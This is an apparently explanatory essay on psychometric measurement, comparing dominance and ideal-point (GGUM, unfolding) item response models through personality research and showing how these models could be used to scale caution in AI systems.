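An investigator usually knows neither the respondents' trait levels nor the items' locations and has to estimate both from the same table of answers. Joint maximum likelihood chooses the trait levels and locations that together make the observed answers most probable. But each new respondent adds another trait level to estimate, so, as Wu and colleagues explain, the usual guarantee that estimates converge on the true values fails if the number of respondents grows while the test stays the same length.

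Marginal maximum likelihood avoids this problem by treating the trait levels as draws from a distribution, typically a normal one. The program starts with a guess at the item parameters and calculates how probable each trait level is for each respondent, given their answers. It then re-estimates the item parameters by averaging over those levels, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle. It estimates each respondent's trait level afterwards. Bayesian sampling is much slower, but it produces a distribution of plausible values for each unknown, which matters for unfolding models because the distribution may have two peaks.

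AI evaluators will probably have too few respondents. The smallest sample in the simulations by Liu and Chalmers had 250 respondents, whereas the studies of refusal and sycophancy in the previous section covered 21 and 106 language models. With 250 respondents and mirt, the typical error in the worst-estimated location was 0.34 for the full GGUM and 0.13 for a simpler version in which all items have the same thresholds and a discrimination of 1. The simpler version looks more practical for a small set of language models, but each simulation fitted the same model that had generated the data. With real data, the assumption that all items have the same thresholds might be wrong.

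The answers don't determine the scale completely. Adding a constant to every trait level and every location leaves all probabilities unchanged, and so does stretching the scale if the discriminations shrink to match. Programs therefore fix the mean and variance of the trait. In an unfolding model, the direction of the scale is undetermined too. A respondent at 1 is two units from an item at 3, and reversing all the signs puts them at −1 and −3, still two units apart. The data therefore can't show which end of the scale is the cautious one, and Merhof and Meiser stress that both solutions are equally correct. Requiring positive discriminations settles the direction on an ability test, where a right answer should indicate more ability, but not in the GGUM, where the discriminations are positive in both solutions.

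The investigator therefore has to choose a direction. Liu and Chalmers advise giving the program starting values whose signs match the wording of the statements. For example, "I refuse whenever a request could conceivably be misused" would get a positive starting value on a caution scale. Lei and Rodriguez (2026), in *Modeling Ordinal Survey Data with Unfolding Models*, instead choose one respondent and fix the sign of that respondent's position after fitting the model.

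Even then, it may be unclear which side of an item a respondent is on. Suppose a GGUM item at 0 offers "disagree", "agree" and "strongly agree", with a discrimination of 2 and thresholds of −2 and −1. A respondent at 0 would usually choose "strongly agree" and has only a 0.12 chance of choosing "agree". At −1.5 and at +1.5, the chance of choosing "agree" is 0.57. An answer of "agree" therefore makes trait values around −1.5 and +1.5 likely and values near 0 unlikely. An item with a rising or falling curve can help show which side the respondent is on. If the same respondent also scores 1 on a 2PL item with a discrimination of 2 and a difficulty of 0, then +1.5 becomes 20 times as likely as −1.5.

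This happens often in practice. Lei and Rodriguez analysed the answers of 2,621 Americans to ten questions on immigration, and under the GGUM 61 per cent of them had a trait distribution with more than one peak. Under the model they propose, the figure was 8.1 per cent, and these were often people who had expressed no strong preference on the questions with rising or falling curves. Lei and Rodriguez recommend avoiding short questionnaires made up mostly of intermediate items. GGUM2004 adds to the problem by reporting only the mean of each distribution. The mean of two peaks at −1.5 and +1.5 is 0, which is probably not the respondent's true position.

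### Where an item is informative

An answer locates a respondent more precisely when the response probability P changes quickly with theta. Psychometricians measure this precision with Fisher information. For an item scored 0 or 1, it is the squared slope of the response curve divided by P(1 − P). The total information is the sum across items, and the standard error of a trait estimate is roughly 1 divided by the square root of that total.

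For the 2PL, an item's information is a²P(1 − P), which is greatest at the item's difficulty, where P is 0.5. With a discrimination of 1, the maximum is 0.25. Sixteen such items with difficulties at the respondent's level would give a total information of 4 and a standard error of 0.5. The table compares this 2PL item with the GGUM item from the worked example, which has the same discrimination.

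| Distance between respondent and item | 2PL information | GGUM P(agree) | GGUM information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.73 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

The GGUM curve is flat at its peak, so small differences in theta there do not change the chance of agreement and cannot be detected from the answer. Information is greatest about 1.3 units from the peak, on either side. To measure a moderately cautious system precisely, an evaluator would therefore need statements somewhat above and below its level, and the statement that describes it best would be of little use. However, Fisher information concerns only small shifts. The GGUM item is informative at +2 in that it helps distinguish +2 from +2.2, but it cannot distinguish +2 from −2.

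The Gaussian curve behaves differently because its peak is 1. At the peak, the squared slope and P(1 − P) are both zero, so the information is undefined. Right beside the peak, the information is close to its highest value, 2a². The model assumes that a respondent exactly at the item's location never disagrees, so a single disagreement would prove that the respondent was not there. I would not rely on this apparent precision, because it depends entirely on that assumption.

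The immigration survey had items of both kinds. One statement would let undocumented immigrants stay legally, but only if they met requirements such as learning English and paying a large fine. Its curve peaks near the middle, so it was least informative about people near 0. Another statement would require all undocumented immigrants to return home. It was most informative about people near 0 because its curve is steep there.

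### A 2026 alternative for ordinal surveys

Lei and Rodriguez (January 2026) object that the GGUM allows only one kind of peak. Whatever its parameters, the probability of the strongest disagreement approaches 1 at both ends of the scale, so the model cannot describe a statement with which both extremes strongly agree. Such statements can easily appear in a questionnaire, because if both extremes reject a claim, they should accept its opposite. An AI evaluator could create a similar item by scoring errors instead of right answers on the question about the four-week cough, since the careless and the overcautious assistant would both score 1.

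Reversing the scores solves the problem if the investigator knows beforehand which items need it. Otherwise the GGUM tends to give such an item a nearly flat curve, as though it had nothing to do with the trait. Lei and Rodriguez also consider it unrealistic that the two sides of a GGUM curve mirror each other. In their analysis, strong Democrats objected to the conditions for legal residence much more mildly than strong Republicans objected to legal residence itself, but the GGUM had to model both objections as equally strong.

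The ordinal probit unfolding model represents the possible answers as points on the trait scale. For a statement that moderates accept, "strongly agree" has a single point in the middle, and each weaker answer has two points, one on each side, with the "strongly disagree" points farthest out. The respondent tends to choose the answer with the closest point. More exactly, each point has a value equal to minus its squared distance from the respondent, plus random noise, and the respondent gives the answer whose point has the highest value.

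In a yes-or-no item without noise, if "agree" is at 0 and "disagree" is at −2 and +6, respondents between −1 and +3 agree, because the boundaries are halfway between the points. The two "disagree" points can be at different distances from "agree". If the one at +6 moves towards infinity, the upper boundary disappears with it and everyone above −1 agrees, which makes the item a dominance item. To handle reversed statements, the model includes an indicator for each item that can reverse the order of the answers, and the program estimates it from the data.

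Lei and Rodriguez compared three models on the immigration survey, using a measure of fit that penalises complexity and on which lower is better. The graded response model scored 77,064, the GGUM 69,431 and the new model 68,591. Allowing peaks therefore improved the score about nine times as much as adding the more flexible shape. However, the survey favoured unfolding models, because its designers expected most of the questions to draw disagreement from both extremes. None of the ten questions needed reversing, so these data did not test the remedy for statements that both extremes accept.

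*A Novel Class of Unfolding Models for Binary Preference Data* (Lei and Rodriguez, 2023) had already presented a version of the model for binary responses, which are more common in AI evaluation. This version fitted votes in the US Congress better than the GGUM did. *pumBayes* (2025) provides software for models of this type.

The new ordinal model still left much unexplained. Its 95 per cent intervals contained the observed rank correlation for only 29 of the 45 pairs of questions, compared with 24 for each of the other two models. The estimation was also not entirely stable. A standard check that compares several independent runs of the program should give a value close to 1, but it gave around 3 for some item parameters. In simulated data, the parameters that were hardest to recover included those for the side of a curve where there were no respondents. Poor estimates of these parameters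 may have little effect on the curve among the people surveyed, but they provide almost no reliable information about more extreme respondents.

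## What happened when both models were fitted to human personality tests

For about twenty years, personality researchers have fitted dominance and ideal-point models to the same questionnaires. Their results are relevant to AI evaluation because personality traits are tendencies, just as caution and deference are, and because these researchers had far more respondents than researchers who study language models have. They still disagree about which model suits personality, partly because most of the questionnaires they analysed could not have settled the question.

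### The 16PF study

According to Brown and Maydeu-Olivares in *Issues not to be overlooked in the dominance versus ideal point controversy*, the modern dispute began when Fritz Drasgow and his colleagues fitted single-trait dominance models to personality scales and found that the models did not reproduce the answers well. They then tried a method that doesn't fix the shape of the curve in advance, and some of the resulting curves suggested an ideal-point model.

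In *Item Responding in Personality Assessment* (2006), Stark, Chernyshenko, Drasgow and Williams fitted two ideal-point and two dominance models to answers from the fifth edition of the Sixteen Personality Factor Questionnaire (16PF). The ideal-point models did as well as the dominance models or better. The researchers' explanation was that an ideal-point model can describe both items whose curves only rise and items whose curves don't.

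*Ideal Point Modeling of Non-cognitive Constructs* also compares the scores people received under the two models. Over the whole sample, the scores correlated at about 0.98, so an employer who only wanted a rough ranking could use either model. Because employers often hire from the top of a ranking, the researchers also looked at the 100 people out of 2,000 with the highest ideal-point scores. Within this group, the correlation was about −0.40 for some traits.

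The two methods must have ranked the highest scorers in substantially different orders. Correlations usually shrink when a researcher looks only at people with similar scores, but that doesn't explain a negative correlation. If the two scores had followed a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.98, the correlation among the top 5 per cent would still have been about 0.88.

A likely reason is that the two models score disagreement differently. Suppose two people both agree with the most extreme statements about orderliness, but only one of them also agrees with a milder statement. The dominance model gives the higher score to the person who agreed with the milder statement. The ideal-point model may give the higher score to the person who rejected it, because she may have found it too mild to describe her. A group selected for high ideal-point scores would contain many people like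 her. Determining which ranking is more accurate requires evidence beyond the correlation, such as how the people later performed at work.

### Why good fit proved so little

Makers of most personality scales chose items with methods that assume dominance. Likert's method drops statements whose ratings correlate poorly with the total score. An invented example shows how thoroughly this removes intermediate items.

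Suppose a sample has five groups of equal size, with trait levels of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. They respond to three statements, located at 0, 1 and 2. Each statement follows the GGUM with a discrimination of 1 and a threshold of −1.

| Statement's location | Agreement at −2 | at −1 | at 0 | at 1 | at 2 | Correlation with the trait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.29 | 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0 |
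| 1 | 0.12 | 0.29 | 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.29 | 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.53 |

All three statements depend equally strongly on the trait, but a developer who keeps only those with a correlation above 0.4 will keep just the last one. Agreement with that statement rises steadily across the whole sample. A dominance model will therefore fit a scale made of such statements well, even though an ideal-point process produced all the answers.

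On such a scale, a good fit for an ideal-point model is equally weak evidence that people answered by an ideal-point process. As the previous section showed, a GGUM curve looks like a 2PL curve when its peak lies beyond nearly all the respondents. The explanation Stark and his co-authors gave for their result therefore also limits what can be concluded from it. When an ideal-point model fits as well as a dominance model, the answers may have come from either process. A better fit is more informative, but the GGUM has three parameters for a yes-or-no item and the 2PL has only two, so a fair comparison has to allow for the extra one. It also helps to check that the improvement comes from items whose curves actually fall past the peak.

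The same selection could explain why the two kinds of score agreed so closely in the 16PF sample. *Ideal Point Modeling of Non-cognitive Constructs* reports that Stark and his co-authors suggested this themselves. If a scale contains hardly any intermediate items, the two models' scores will differ little except for people at the far end.

*성격검사문항에 대한 이상점 반응 모형의 적용* (이, 2008), a Korean study of conscientiousness, had similarly mixed results. It used a new scale with five-point ratings, made from items in the public International Personality Item Pool. Both models fitted nearly all the items about equally well, although the curves for some items looked more like those of an ideal-point model. The scores from the two models also predicted measures related to academic achievement almost equally well.

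### Three ways to build an orderliness scale

Researchers can avoid much of the selection problem by starting with unfiltered items. Chernyshenko, Stark and colleagues (2007), in *Constructing Personality scales under the Assumptions of an Ideal Point Response Process*, began with a large and varied pool of items about order, the tendency to be neat and organised. They built scales from the pool using classical test theory (which relies on statistics such as each item's correlation with the total score), dominance item response theory, and ideal-point item response theory.

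Each method could keep the items that suited it, whereas fitting several models to one finished questionnaire gives them all the same items. A statement such as "My room neatness is about average" would probably fail the first two methods, since very tidy and very untidy people should both reject it, but the ideal-point method can accommodate it. Chernyshenko and colleagues compared how much of the item pool each method used, how well each model fitted and how precisely each scale measured people. They also compared validity, meaning whether the scores related to other measures as orderliness should and whether they predicted outside criteria.

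The researchers concluded that the ideal-point method gave test developers more flexibility without harming the validity of the scores. This is a good reason to allow intermediate items in a questionnaire, but a weaker reason to replace existing questionnaires, because a developer who spends money on a new scale would want better predictions, and the researchers claim only that predictions got no worse. They also studied only one trait, orderliness, which is unusually easy to describe at a moderate level.

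### The exchange of 2010

In 2010, Drasgow and colleagues drew on these findings to argue that ideal-point methods were superior for measuring personality and that the older methods descended from Likert's were misguided. They also described several practical uses in which they expected ideal-point methods to bring improvements. The journal *Industrial and Organizational Psychology* published ten commentaries alongside their article.

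In the title of his commentary, Steven Reise grants that Thurstone may have been right about attitudes but denies that the three authors had made the case for personality. Separating the two is sensible because an attitude scale like Thurstone's runs between two opposing views, and a moderate view can have content of its own. But some personality traits range from little of a quality to a lot of it, and a middling level may be hard to describe as anything except a moderate amount.

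Frederick Oswald and Kraig Schell conceded in their title that Thurstone was right, "but so far Likert was not wrong". They wanted to see practical gains. Both kinds of model had produced almost the same overall ranking in the 16PF study, and the orderliness study had found no loss of validity, so neither study gave practitioners an obvious reason to change. The models did rank the top scorers in the 16PF study differently, which could matter in hiring, but only if the ideal-point ranking was the better one.

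In their reply, *Improving the Measurement of Psychological Variables*, Drasgow, Chernyshenko and Stark (2010) made a much narrower claim than that Likert scaling is misguided. They conceded that Likert's method was undoubtedly good enough for building and using straightforward scales, but insisted that more complex problems need a correct model of how people respond. They discussed four such problems: working out how many traits a questionnaire measures, adaptive testing, comparing items between groups, and differences in how individuals respond.

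The argument about the number of traits is the most general of the four. If answers follow an ideal-point process, an ordinary factor analysis, which assumes dominance, can find a second trait that does not exist. In adaptive testing, a computer chooses each new statement from the previous answers, so it needs an accurate curve for every statement. The reply's point about adaptive testing was reasonable in theory, but nine years later McMillan (2019), in *Computerized Adaptive Testing for Ideal Point Personality Assessment*, still described the evidence for adaptive personality tests as coming mainly from dominance models.

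### What respondents compare themselves with

Brown and Maydeu-Olivares accepted that people compare themselves with the statements they read, but questioned whether people always ask how close a statement is to them. On their alternative account, each statement has some appeal for a respondent, who agrees if the appeal exceeds a threshold. Someone reading "I am organized" may just check whether he is organised enough to say yes. Being far more organised than that gives him no reason to say no, so the probability of agreement only rises as people become more organised.

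They also pointed out that hills in the data need not come from an ideal-point process. Their example is the statement "I enjoy chatting quietly with a friend at a café". It could be an intermediate item on an extraversion scale, or a dominance item that measures introversion and warmth together. In the second case, recluses would disagree because they lack warmth, and partygoers because they aren't introverted enough.

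For instance, suppose people agree with an item only if they are warm enough to want company and quiet enough to want very little of it. Let theta be extraversion, and suppose that at any given theta the two conditions are independent and are met with probabilities logistic(2(theta + 1)) and logistic(−2(theta − 1)). The first probability rises steadily with extraversion and the second falls steadily, but the probability of agreement is their product, which is 0.12 at an extraversion of −2, 0.78 at 0 and 0.12 at +2. A researcher who measured only extraversion would therefore see agreement peak at a middle level.

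Brown and Maydeu-Olivares concluded that researchers cannot decide between the two accounts from fit alone and need a good theory of the trait. They added that the second trait may go unnoticed if no other item on the questionnaire measures it. For the café statement, researchers could measure warmth separately and compare people who are equally extraverted. The warmer ones should agree more often if the statement mixes two traits, but warmth should make no difference if it measures only extraversion.

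Drasgow and his colleagues suspected that psychologists using dominance models had mistaken one trait with an ideal-point process for two traits. Brown and Maydeu-Olivares thought it equally likely that researchers using ideal-point models had mistaken several traits with dominance processes for one trait with an ideal-point process. The 2006 comparison cannot rule out the second possibility for any item that the ideal-point models fitted better.

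Reversing the scoring of every item might also change which model fits better, even though nobody has given a different answer. If a researcher records "disagree" as 1 instead of "agree", a dominance curve reverses direction and fits equally well. An ideal-point curve turns from a hill into a valley, which the GGUM, as the previous section noted, cannot describe. Brown and Maydeu-Olivares refer to an earlier analysis in which the parameters and the fit depended on whether the researchers modelled satisfaction or dissatisfaction with life.

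They also worried about accuracy, because in simulations the parameters of an earlier ideal-point model had been much harder to recover than those of the corresponding dominance model. Estimation programs have improved since 2010, but the GGUM's trouble with the immigration survey in the previous section shows that the worry is still partly justified.

Some researchers believed that forced-choice questionnaires, which ask people which of two statements describes them better, required an ideal-point model. Brown and Maydeu-Olivares replied that a model of how people choose between statements is separate from a model of how each statement relates to a trait, so either a dominance or an ideal-point model would work. They cited a 2001 proof that such choices cannot distinguish the two kinds of model.

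A little algebra shows why this can happen. Let the appeal of a statement at b be −(theta − b)², so that it drops with distance on both sides. For statements at 1 and 3, the difference in appeal is

−(theta − 1)² + (theta − 3)² = 8 − 4 × theta.

The squared terms cancel, leaving a straight line. The chance of choosing the statement at 1 always falls as theta increases, as it would under a dominance model. To tell which process produced the answers, researchers therefore need people to respond to statements one at a time.

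### Writing statements for the middle

Both sides agreed that only intermediate items could settle the dispute. Brown and Maydeu-Olivares gave "My life has had about equal amounts of ups and downs" as an example of a useful one. They argued that such items are rare partly because good ones are difficult to write, not only because they correlate weakly with the total score.

Many test writers try to express a middling level of a trait by adding a condition, as in a statement that the respondent owns a daily organiser but struggles to keep it up to date. People without an organiser can't sensibly answer, and neither can people who keep theirs in perfect order, because half of the statement is false for them. Brown and Maydeu-Olivares report that respondents find such items extremely frustrating, and would discard most of these items whichever model was used. In an ideal-point analysis, the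 respondents' confusion could easily be mistaken for real disagreement from people above and below the level the statement describes.

Comparing respondents with other people avoids the double statement, but whether you call your room "about as neat as average" depends on whose rooms you have in mind. Extreme items can have the same defect. If people answer "I am more outgoing than most people" by comparing themselves with those around them, outgoing Spaniards might score lower on sociability than Finns. Situational details can also distract respondents. Some may care more about the café in the earlier example than about the amount of company, and their answers are then a poor measure of extraversion.

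Researchers have since tried to write better intermediate items. Cao (2013), in *Developing ideal intermediate items for the ideal point model*, gave 355 college students personality and vocational interest scales that included four kinds of purpose-written intermediate items, called Frequency, Average, Condition and Transition. The ideal-point model fitted the scales satisfactorily and the dominance model did not. *Developing Ideal Intermediate Personality Items for the Ideal Point Model* (2015) reports the same pattern for personality in a student sample and in a sample from MTurk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks.

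These results are better evidence for ideal-point responding than the 16PF study, because a dominance model had a real chance to fail and did. But they apply to scales with items written to produce peaks. People who use ordinary scales without such items may never notice the difference between the two models. The 2015 study also found that the proportion of intermediate items affected both the fit and the validity of a scale, so whether an ideal-point model fits personality depends on the questionnaire.

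Both studies found that the Average items worked best, even though these appear to be just the kind that Brown and Maydeu-Olivares distrusted. The two findings can be reconciled, since students at the same college probably compare themselves with much the same people. Their answers may then produce a clean peak, even though the same item would be misleading in a comparison between countries. A language model's frame of reference is even less clear. If a model agrees that its caution is "about average", it may be comparing itself with people, with other models or with nothing in particular.

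In the 2015 study, the intermediate items did provide more information than extreme items about respondents with high trait levels, which fits the calculation in the previous section. This gain in precision depends on the model being right, because researchers calculate the information from the fitted curves.

Few tests have used these ideas. *The Development of an Ideal Point Measure of Extraversion* (Williamson, 2015) describes what was then the first extraversion scale built on ideal-point principles, almost ninety years after Thurstone's article.

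### When a job is at stake

Job applicants may treat a personality questionnaire as a test to pass. A very tidy applicant may find "I keep my desk reasonably tidy" too weak a description of her habits, but still agree because disagreeing might look bad. If many applicants do this, the tidiest ones no longer agree less often than moderately tidy ones, and the item behaves like a dominance item.

*Do Applicants and Incumbents Respond to Personality Items Similarly?* tested this idea with 1,509 applicants and 1,568 people who already had jobs. The hypothesis was that applicants' curves would fold less at high trait levels. The study used the GGUM and found that 50 of the 90 items functioned differently in the two groups, which means that applicants and job holders with the same trait level had different chances of giving a particular response.

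That is a large number, but an item can function differently without any loss of folding, for example because its peak may have moved or its discrimination may have changed. Also, with so many people in each group, even a small difference can be statistically detectable. *Ideal Point Modeling of Non-cognitive Constructs* calls the support for different response processes "qualified", which seems right.

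Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2019) compared high and low stakes in two experiments, one between groups and one within the same people. This is a better test of the effect of stakes than comparing applicants with employees, who may differ in many other ways. Ideal-point models fitted slightly better than dominance models in both experiments, at high and low stakes alike. So competing for a job apparently doesn't make people answer a personality questionnaire as they would an ability test, although such a small advantage in fit is open to all the doubts already described.

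### Traits and items that favour each model

The case for ideal-point models is strongest for attitudes, especially when the statements cover the middle of a dispute. In the immigration survey from the previous section, the GGUM fitted far better than the graded response model. Moderate political statements are definite enough for people at both extremes to reject, and they are fairly easy to write.

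*Ideal Point Modeling of Non-cognitive Constructs* also lists studies in which ideal-point models fitted vocational interests and emotions well. It predicts clear peaks in agreement for traits with two opposite poles, such as happiness and sadness, provided that the questionnaire has items covering the whole range between them. An elated person and one who is only content may both hesitate to call themselves "happy", because the word is too weak for the first and too strong for the second. Someone near the middle may agree with both "slightly happy" and "slightly unhappy", which would look contradictory if each statement measured only the amount of one emotion.

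In personality tests, which model fits better depends more on how the items are worded than on which trait they measure. "I am organized" has no obvious upper limit, so a dominance model should suit it, and most existing scales consist of statements like this. A statement about being average in neatness measures the same trait but is better suited to an ideal-point model. According to the same review, traits that everyone wants to have may also produce less folding, because people are less inclined to reject a favourable statement for being too weak.

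Nearly all these studies compare different people, but the theory is about how one person responds to a statement. The review describes a 2018 study that examined responses within individuals, for attitudes, emotions and personality. The answers fitted an ideal-point model more consistently than a dominance model. People with high verbal ability or conscientiousness were more likely to answer as the ideal-point model predicts, perhaps because they compared themselves with the statement more carefully. This supports one of the four claims in the 2010 reply, that respondents differ in how they answer, but it also makes it harder to fit a single model to everybody.

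More recently, Merhof developed a framework in which both processes can influence the same rating, as with the neutral midpoints discussed in the previous section.

Brown and Maydeu-Olivares chose a model by first reading the items and classifying each as dominance or ideal-point. If all the items were of one kind, they fitted the corresponding model. If the items were mixed, they started with an ideal-point model, since a dominance item can be modelled as an ideal-point item with a distant peak, and then fitted a dominance model for comparison. In every case they also tried models with several traits. They sometimes kept the dominance model even when some items were intermediate, because of the problems with estimation, scoring and extra traits.

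## What goes wrong when a disposition is scaled as an ability

Brown and Maydeu-Olivares kept a dominance model for a questionnaire with intermediate items. They accepted the errors this model makes when respondents disagree from above, rejecting an item because they have more of the trait than it expresses. They did so to avoid the errors an ideal-point model can make when no respondents disagree in this way.

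### Extreme respondents ranked in the middle

Suppose six AI systems differ only in caution and respond to three statements, located at −1, 0 and +1 on the caution scale. The statements might be "I would rather act than ask", "I give my best guess and say how sure I am" and "I usually ask before I act". Agreement with each follows the Gaussian curve with a discrimination of 1. The evaluator treats the statements as a Likert scale, so she reverses the score on the first, because it expresses low caution, and adds up the three scores.

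| Caution (theta) | Statement at −1, reversed | Statement at 0 | Statement at +1 | Expected sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.39 | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.54 |
| −1 | 0.00 | 0.61 | 0.14 | 0.74 |
| 0 | 0.39 | 1.00 | 0.61 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 0.86 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 2.47 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.14 | 0.61 | 1.73 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 1.15 |

The sum rises until caution reaches about 0.8 and then falls. The most cautious system scores well below the average one because it rejects the last two statements as too mild, and the evaluator counts this as a lack of caution. The equal correctness scores of the reckless and overcautious systems were a different problem, caused by the answer key rather than the shape of the item curves.

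Adding a fourth, more extreme statement at +3 would help. The most cautious system's expected sum would then be 2.15, slightly above the average system's 2.01 but still below the 2.61 of the system at 1. An ideal-point model would not fix the problem with the original three statements, because systems at −3 and +3 would each reject all three about 85 per cent of the time, and no scoring method can distinguish two systems when their answers are identical.

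In *Examining the Process of Responding to Circumplex Scales of Interpersonal Values Items*, Ling, Zhang and colleagues (2015) looked for such misranking in 1,894 students' answers to a questionnaire with eight scales of eight items each. Respondents rated how important various experiences with other people were to them. Across all the students, the correlation between ordinary scale scores and GGUM estimates ranged from 0.71 to 0.97 across the scales. Among the 100 students with the highest GGUM estimates, it was 0.84 for assertive values, but only 0.03 for submissive values and −0.17 for values that were both submissive and distant.

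Part of this drop comes from looking only at students with similar estimates, as in the 16PF study. If the two scores were jointly normal, the three correlations in the top group would be about 0.83, 0.35 and 0.50. Selection therefore explains the whole drop for assertive values. On five of the eight scales, the drop was about what selection would produce, or smaller. The other three scales contained 17 of the 18 items whose curves folded most strongly. On those scales, the expected total score fell at high trait levels, as it does in the table.

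The sum scores are wrong only if the ideal-point model is right. Ling and colleagues report that their ideal-point model, the GGUM, fitted better than the dominance model, with an average misfit of 2.35 against 6.37. They report a much larger advantage on the Akaike information criterion, where lower is better, with 13,952 against 38,779. I find the second gap hard to believe. It implies that the GGUM gave the students' actual answers a typical probability of 0.63, while the dominance model gave them 0.28. Changing the shape of the curves is unlikely to improve prediction that much, and the two models were fitted with separate programs, which may have calculated the criterion differently.

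### Useful items that look useless

The middle statement in this example, like the intermediate statements that Likert's method drops, is uncorrelated with caution in any population symmetric around 0. A system at +1 is as likely to agree as a system at −1, so their contributions to the correlation cancel. The statement is also uncorrelated with the sum of the other two scores, and a two-parameter logistic model would give it a discrimination near zero.

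Deleting the middle statement makes sense if the evaluator is going to add up the scores. If caution is normally distributed in the population with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the sum of all three scores correlates with caution at 0.59, and dropping the middle statement raises the correlation to 0.67. But the evaluator would be wrong to conclude that the statement is unrelated to caution. Agreement with it falls from 0.61 at a caution of 1 to 0.01 at 3, so under an ideal-point model it helps distinguish a fairly cautious system from an extremely cautious one.

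The zero correlation also depends on which models answer. Suppose average caution is −1 in one family of language models and +1 in another, both with a standard deviation of 1. Agreement with the middle statement then correlates with caution at +0.55 in the first family and −0.55 in the second. An evaluator using a dominance model would conclude that the statement measures opposite things in the two families, even though every language model's answers follow the same curve. Comparing items between groups was one of the four problems for which Drasgow and colleagues insisted on a correct model of responding.

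### A second factor from a single trait

Factor analysis tries to explain the correlations among many items by a few underlying factors, and assumes that each item has a straight-line relation with each factor. Mark Davison worked out in 1977, in *On a Metric, Unidimensional Unfolding Model for Attitudinal and Developmental Data*, what happens when responses depend instead on the squared distance between person and item. A little algebra shows why one factor isn't enough. If the score on an item at b is c − (theta − b)², then

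score = (c − b²) + 2b × theta − theta².

Each item's score combines theta and theta squared, in proportions that depend on the item's location. A linear factor model therefore needs one factor for theta and another for its square to reproduce the scores. In a population symmetric around 0, these two factors are uncorrelated, so the second looks like an independent trait even though the first completely determines it. *Ideal Point Modeling of Non-cognitive Constructs* credits Davison with proving that principal components analysis, a close relative of factor analysis, finds two components in such data and that the second is spurious.

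Davison also showed that the correlations between items form a "simplex-like pattern", in which they fall as the items get further apart. The three caution statements follow this pattern. If caution is normally distributed and no scores are reversed, neighbouring statements correlate at 0.11 and the two outer ones at −0.37. A common rule is to keep every component with an eigenvalue above 1, meaning that it accounts for more variance than a single item does. Here the eigenvalues are 1.37, 1.05 and 0.58, so the rule keeps two components. The first contrasts the outer statements and orders the systems by caution. The second gives all three statements positive weights, with by far the largest on the middle one, so it mostly measures how close a system is to the middle of the scale.

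An investigator can check for the artefact by plotting respondents' scores on the two factors against each other. Two unrelated traits should produce a cloud of points, whereas one trait with an ideal-point process should produce an arch, with respondents from both extremes of the trait at one end of the second factor and moderates at the other. Random error blurs the arch, and three yes-or-no items are far too few to show it.

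The best-known case is a dispute, now more than fifty years old, over whether happiness and sadness are two independent dimensions or opposite ends of one. *Ideal Point Modeling of Non-cognitive Constructs* reports that many researchers treat them as independent, mainly because of factor analyses. The review favours an ideal-point explanation, in which many people near the middle of a single dimension agree with mild descriptions of both happiness and sadness, which weakens the negative correlation between the two. One dimension could therefore have produced the two factors, but this isn't established, because some people may really feel happy and sad at once.

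A real second trait can also go undetected. Brown and Maydeu-Olivares cite a 1994 conference paper by M. V. Levine whose title claims that whenever a two-dimensional model fits a data set well, some model with fewer dimensions fits it equally well. Extra dimensions in refusal data could likewise be real traits or artefacts.

### Curved relations that look straight

Suppose users rate the usefulness of the six AI systems, and each rating equals 10 − (theta − 1)². From the least to the most cautious system, the ratings are 1, 6, 9, 10, 9 and 6, so caution above a theta of 1 makes a system less useful. Ranking the systems by their expected sums places the overcautious ones among the moderately reckless and average ones, which puts the ratings in the order 1, 6, 6, 9, 9 and 10. Usefulness never falls as the score rises in this ranking, so a developer who saw only these scores would conclude that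 more caution is always better.

Carter, Dalal and colleagues (2014), in *Uncovering Curvilinear Relationships Between Conscientiousness and Job Performance*, proposed that this had happened in research on employees. A very conscientious worker may delay a project until it is perfect or follow rules that don't apply, so performance could decline at the top of the scale. Of the 34 regression analyses they counted in seven earlier articles, 15 found a significant curve. All seven articles scored conscientiousness under the dominance assumption. The samples ranged from 43 accountants to 1,010 federal law enforcement trainees. *A large sample investigation of the presence of nonlinear personality-job performance relationships* attributes some of the confusion in this field to small and unsystematic samples.

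Carter and colleagues then analysed two samples of their own. In the first, 1,258 employees answered 15 items on conscientiousness, and in the second, 1,570 employees of a retail chain answered ten. Supervisors rated three aspects of performance in the first sample and five in the second. The researchers scored conscientiousness in four ways and checked whether adding the square of the score improved the prediction of each rating.

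| Scoring method | Significant curves, first sample | Significant curves, second sample |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating | 2 of 3 | 1 of 5 |
| Factor score | 2 of 3 | 1 of 5 |
| Graded response model | 2 of 3 | 4 of 5 |
| GGUM | 3 of 3 | 5 of 5 |

The curves were shallow. With GGUM scores, the squared term explained between 0.6 and 2.1 per cent of the variation in the ratings. For task performance in the first sample, the predicted rating peaked when conscientiousness was about 0.8 standard deviations above the mean. At two standard deviations above the mean, it was only 0.16 points below that peak, on a ten-point scale where the ratings had a standard deviation of 1.62.

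It is also unclear how much the ideal-point assumption contributed. Six of the eight curves appeared under the graded response model, which is a dominance model, twice as many as appeared with the average rating. In the second sample, the graded response model also described the relations among the items better, with an average misfit of 5.5 for pairs of items and 6.1 for triples, against 8.8 and 9.9 under the GGUM. Carter and colleagues answer that the usual cut-off for acceptable misfit is too strict for pairs and triples. That is a fair point about whether either model fits well enough, but it doesn't explain why the GGUM fitted worse.

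They expected the practical benefit to appear in hiring decisions. In the first sample, the ten people whose GGUM scores predicted the best performance had an average task rating of 6.32, compared with 5.94 for the ten chosen by average ratings. With only ten people in each group and standard deviations of 1.6 and 1.8, the difference could easily be due to chance.

A third sample of 1,737 employees provided a stronger test, because the researchers applied the equations from the second sample to new people and looked at objective outcomes. Selecting the top 100 by GGUM scores instead of average ratings reduced departures for poor performance by 33 to 100 per cent, depending on which aspect of performance the researchers predicted. Such round fractions suggest that only a few people were involved. Departures for a new job increased, in some comparisons by 128 per cent, which the researchers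 attribute to better employees being more attractive to other firms. They may be right, but a decrease could also have been counted in favour of the GGUM scores, because an employer would have welcomed it.

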